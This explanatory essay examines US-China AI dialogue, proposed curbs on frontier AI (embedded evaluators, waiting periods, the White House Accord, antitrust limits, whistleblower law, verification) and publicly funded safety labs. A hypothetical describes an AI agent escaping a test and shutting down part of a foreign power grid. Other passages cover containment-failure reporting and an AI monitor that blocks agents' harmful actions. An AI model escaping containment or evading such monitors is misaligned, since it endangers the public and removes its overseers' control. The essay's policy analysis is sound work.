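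American and Chinese scientists still collaborate despite the rivalry. *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, just under 3% and about the same share as the year before. Migration has been more important than joint papers. According to the think tank MacroPolo, people who took their first degree in China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those who took theirs in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 such researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025. Many of the people competing with China in AI therefore have former classmates there, though the rivalry gives both sides reasons to be careful about what they say to each other.

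### The state visit of September 2026

Official talks started badly. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

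Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement of the first round, which took place in New York in September as part of trade negotiations. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* named the leaders of the two sides as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who are both economic officials rather than scientists or soldiers.

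During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue, gave it a name, and set its next meeting for November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries.

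Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test and shuts down part of the Chinese electricity grid. Chinese officials trace the attack to American computers and have to decide within hours whether it was deliberate. A quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation, but the company would first have to notice the escape and tell its own government. Beijing would then have to believe the warning, even though a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. The channel will be much more useful if the two sides have already agreed what evidence should accompany a warning.

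They had published no such agreement by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had more ambitious plans for the dialogue itself. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that when Bessent returned from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in every major military action.

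### Did the scientists' talks help?

The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced their governments. In their 2024 Venice statement, the scientists asked countries to prepare together for emergencies, and in London they called arrangements for sharing information about AI-enabled attacks "essential". Five months later the governments agreed on an incident channel. Some of the Chinese participants also had a way to reach their government, because they help run a national AI safety body.

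However, the governments had other reasons to act. They had already discussed AI in 2024, Trump and Xi had agreed on new talks in May, and the attack on Hugging Face in July made a cross-border accident easy to imagine. The officials who negotiated the channel came from the trade talks, and neither government credited the scientists in its announcement. The idea of a hotline between rivals also predates AI, so the governments didn't need IDAIS to suggest it.

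The meetings may not have changed even the scientists' own minds. Zeng had signed the call for a pause and warned the Security Council about extinction before the first dialogue. Pugwash probably changed Soviet scientists' minds, but the IDAIS participants seem to have agreed from the start. Their meetings probably gave officials ready-made proposals and made it more respectable to discuss loss of control, but the evidence that they caused the September agreement is weak.

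Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, explained that scientists alone could not have done it because such work in China needs a "green light from the top". Official approval may therefore help the scientists more than they helped the officials, if it lets engineers from companies and government laboratories join conversations that have so far involved mostly professors.

### Whose interests do the talks serve?

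American sceptics suspect that China talks about safety to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing's aims at the May summit included gaining more time and "strategic space" and heading off new export controls. That assessment was about the whole relationship, but it also applies to AI. China could use the dialogue to learn how American companies test their models, argue that partners should not restrict each other's chips, and present itself to other countries as the responsible power. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme while party to a treaty banning such weapons, so even a signed treaty is weak evidence that a country will comply.

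Chinese sceptics similarly complain that American talk of safety can look like an excuse for keeping China behind. The United States tightened its chip rules in the same week that Trump met Xi, and Bessent said then that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, wants the two countries to build "guardrails and brakes" together. But he also insists that open-source AI does not create insecurity, and Chinese companies depend heavily on releasing open models.

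The London statement suggests that the scientists do not merely repeat Beijing's position. Yao and Zhang signed it even though it says that testing and delay are especially important for open-weight models, and a rule like that would burden Chinese developers more than American ones. Their signatures do not commit the Chinese government to anything, but they are better evidence of independence than signatures on another warning about extinction, which would burden no one.

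Talks between American and Chinese scientists can be worth having even if one side benefits more. If the two countries exchange ways to stop AI agents from escaping, China may learn more because American companies have tested more powerful models, but Americans would still be safer from Chinese accidents. The exchange would be a mistake only if what China learned made its models more dangerous to the United States by more than it reduced the danger from accidents. That is unlikely for containment methods and much more likely for training methods.

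James Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, doubts that arms control is the right model at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He would start with standards and guidelines. Sheehan hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Neither proposal would slow anyone down, and Bessent likewise said the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

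## Which institutions would make restraint less costly?

Talks do not protect anyone who slows down from losing ground to a rival. Most proposed institutions are meant to reduce that risk, either by letting developers see what their rivals are doing or by binding them all to the same rules.

### Inspectors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought the steps need not happen strictly in that order, and expected some to be much harder than others.

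Evaluators would give competing companies better grounds for trusting each other than press releases do. According to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, evaluators would see a company's internal models, logs and messages. They could confirm, for example, that the company had stopped a training run.

Anthropic had already committed to this step when it agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In November METR reported that help from AI had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving. This result was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down, so the fact that METR published it is some evidence of METR's independence.

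Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But Federal Reserve supervisors noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems and did not make the bank fix them in time. When it collapsed in March 2023, 31 of their findings were still unresolved. An AI evaluator who finds a danger similarly depends on somebody with the power to stop the work.

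The plan would also require some researchers to give up company salaries to become inspectors, as Benton did when he joined METR, and those who stayed would have to speak frankly to the inspectors. Because few people understand frontier models, inspectors will often be judging former colleagues or possible future employers.

### A law for frontier companies

Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

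1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal training.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for instance by making a company wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
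5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law could block models under the fifth principle if their safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities. A law would bind every American company. Amodei argued that self-regulation could not replace it, because a single company that broke the voluntary rules could endanger the public even if the others were careful.

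Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Either wait would delay the next model by fewer days than the wait itself lasts, because researchers can keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research with the old model's help, and the new model makes research twice as fast. Without a wait, the work takes 60 days. With a 14-day wait it takes 67, because researchers do 14 days' worth at the old speed and the remaining 106 days' worth in 53 days. The table shows the delay for other invented speeds.

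| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times as fast | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

A waiting period therefore delays progress only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development fastest. But researchers would have to label their work honestly, because Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security research during the wait. The boundary between that research and work that makes models more capable is not always clear, as with the method behind ChatGPT.

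Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial," given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following.

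These steps are better evidence of restraint than a signature on a statement, because no rival had promised to match them. But outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, so they have to take its word for the length of the delay unless the evaluators confirm it. Amodei also calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a law more likely to pass. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed. States could act in the meantime. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that he does not want compliance to protect a company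 from lawsuits.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and to try to stop their systems from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

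The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board should also review whether the company is keeping to the accord, although The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting by then.

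Stan points out that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays also have a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. The December commitments include no similar board for AI, although Trump has said he is considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

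The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It may encourage restraint mainly by giving six competitors the same dates, so that each can see whether the others have kept their promises. The internal teams will need researchers whom managers cannot easily overrule, but the published commitments do not guarantee that independence.

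### When slowing down together is illegal

A company can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to do so could break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the existing ones.

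Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued America's carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement against antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, ruling that people who think competition is harmful should take their argument to Congress. AI researchers who want a professional norm against racing could face a similar objection if their employers turned the norm into a pact.

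Companies can still share safety research or ask the Justice Department to confirm that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Leicht and Singer expect the government would have to remove legal barriers before companies could coordinate the pace of development. They also note that some people think the president could use competition law to stop such coordination. Mandatory limits like Amodei's would largely avoid the problem, since companies that separately obey a law are not conspiring.

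An antitrust exemption would need narrow limits, because executives who meet to discuss how long to delay a model could easily move on to its price. A government official could attend the meetings, and researchers could define the agreed limits precisely enough for the official to notice when the discussion goes beyond them.

### Standards and an international regulator

Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed an international standards body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The body would set safety standards for advanced AI, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Common standards would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by moving to a country with weaker rules. Researchers would have to write the tests and revise them often, because standards written for older models may not cover the dangers of newer ones.

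American nuclear power companies set an encouraging example when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies accept this partly because one accident could turn the public against all of them, and because a government regulator can shut down a plant that ignores the inspectors. They also had little to lose by helping each other, since most had a local monopoly, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide.

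About 400 scientists, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body in an open letter on October 13, 2026. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, describes a narrower task than "regulator" suggests. The body would standardise how developers contain models during tests and record escapes. Companies would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public.

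A body that collected incident reports would let developers learn from each other's accidents, as airlines do, without directly slowing anyone down. It could also narrow developers' disagreements about the danger. Delaying publication would give companies time to fix the weaknesses a report revealed. The plan would fail if companies hid their incidents, so it depends on employees willing to report them.

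Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more powerful "technology stability board" that would also regulate testing and release. Neither body would have much effect on the contest between the United States and China unless both countries joined.

### Protection for people who speak up

American law has long protected many employees who report a crime by their employer, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

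The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, but not proof. She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If the company fires her and she shows in court that her report contributed to the decision, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

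SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and does not protect anyone who goes to the press. It probably would not have covered Jacob Coxon, both because he worked on pretraining and because he made his warning in public. David Robinson's work on safety reports was closer to what the law covers, but his article in *The Atlantic* was not a protected disclosure. European Union rules are broader. They cover contractors and sometimes protect people who go to the press, for example when the public faces imminent danger.

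Legal protection makes it less risky for an employee to enforce a norm against cutting corners, for example by reporting that her company has faked a safety test. It does little to help her oppose the race itself, because an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast probably has nothing specific to report.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The countries that already had weapons promised to work towards disarmament. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024), in which leading countries would regulate their own AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous AI from spreading.

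Such a bargain would mainly affect countries that are not yet in the race. A government that could count on good AI for its hospitals and schools would have less reason to build a frontier model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors usually means less risk. The bargain would do less to restrain the United States and China, since neither depends on the other for a good model. It would also need researchers who could make shared systems useful without giving away dangerous capabilities.

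The nuclear bargain has had mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. But India, which never signed the treaty, made its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq signed and admitted inspectors, who did not discover the extent of its secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

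AI presents two further difficulties. First, a supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel, but it cannot take back a model that another country has downloaded. It could instead offer online access, which it could withdraw, but then the other country's hospitals would depend on the supplier's goodwill. Second, as long as Chinese companies give away good open-weight models, a country can get much of the benefit without promising anything.

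### What could inspectors detect?

Agreements between rivals depend on verification, or checking that a company or country is keeping a commitment. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent". Large data centres are the easiest thing to find, because satellite images show their construction, cooling equipment and power supply. Inspectors could also track sales of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, though smuggling would leave gaps in the records.

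Inspectors who find a data centre still can't tell what its chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training to check the developer's account. This would require suitable chips and access to secret methods. A similar concern, that inspectors would learn military secrets, helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

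Random inspections can be effective against a long training run. Suppose a country has declared 200 data centres and is hiding a forbidden run in four of them. If inspectors visit 20 each month, chosen at random from all 200, they have a 35% chance of reaching at least one of the four in a single month and a 92% chance over a six-month run. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the run when they see it and that the country has declared every data centre.

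A limit on the size of training runs is easier to verify between countries than a ban on recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would find better methods much harder to detect than large training runs, because researchers can develop them through many small experiments. They would also struggle to distinguish a finished model that is designing its successor from one that is writing ordinary software. Amodei's waiting period would be among the hardest rules to check, because somebody would have to see what each new model was working on. Embedded evaluators could do that at Anthropic, but the Chinese government is unlikely to admit foreign evaluators to DeepSeek.

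Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to deal with such problems. Verification suits researchers who want to make restraint possible, because it requires the same knowledge of training as building frontier models does. Leicht and Singer also think Beijing may become more willing to slow down if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### Publicly funded laboratories

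Researchers who don't want to work for a frontier company need other employers. Bengio's LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, and has since attracted public money. It is working on what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. A developer could use it to supervise an AI agent. The system would estimate the probability that an action proposed by the agent would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

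LawZero makes it easier for researchers to leave a company without strengthening a rival. If its method works, it could give companies a safer alternative to the method they are using in the race. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, also offer researchers jobs outside the race.

The $200 million that Canada and Germany have committed is small compared with the billions of dollars that frontier companies spend on computing. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, it would pay for 100 researchers for four years, with nothing left for computing power. LawZero can test its ideas on smaller models, but it may not learn whether they work on frontier models unless governments provide much more money. Governments might then expect a national advantage in return, which would put public researchers under some of the same pressure as company staff.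 Companies could also use a good safety method to make better products and race faster.

### Who gains from the rules?

A common objection to these institutions is that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that "frontier" in Amodei's essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Rules can indeed give large companies an advantage over smaller ones. Compliance costing $50 million a year would take 10% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.1% if it earns $50 billion.

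Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small companies would be exempt until they begin to catch up. His waiting period might even help companies slightly behind the frontier. Anthropic applies it only to models that advance the frontier, so under the same rule those companies could use their newest models immediately. The danger of capture is greater when lawmakers depend on the companies for technical advice, so researchers at universities and public laboratories would be valuable as independent advisers. Cohen similarly wants "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

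People may also object to giving unelected experts so much power. An agency could block a product that millions of people want, on evidence it keeps secret for good reasons, and few voters could judge whether it was right. Experts can also overestimate a danger, as many biologists did with recombinant DNA. Amodei wants a defined legal process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Elected officials could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave experts to measure it, and the courts could hear appeals. Experts would still have considerable power when the measurements were uncertain.

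The hardest objection to answer is that those who refuse to join benefit from the restraint of those who do. Leicht and Singer warn that a single major developer outside an agreement could leave almost as much risk as before. To discourage countries from refusing, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries' AI rules, and that its members refuse to trade in AI products with countries that fail certification. This could work against a small country, but China has a large market of its own and makes many goods that members would not want to give up.

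Another response is a clause that lets members abandon a limit when an outsider breaks it. Britain, France and the United States included one in a 1936 treaty limiting the size of battleships. Japan refused to sign the treaty, and in 1938 it would not say whether it was building larger ships, so the three countries used the clause to raise their limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Japan was secretly building the two largest battleships in history. The clause protected the members from being bound by a limit their rival ignored, but it could not preserve the limit.
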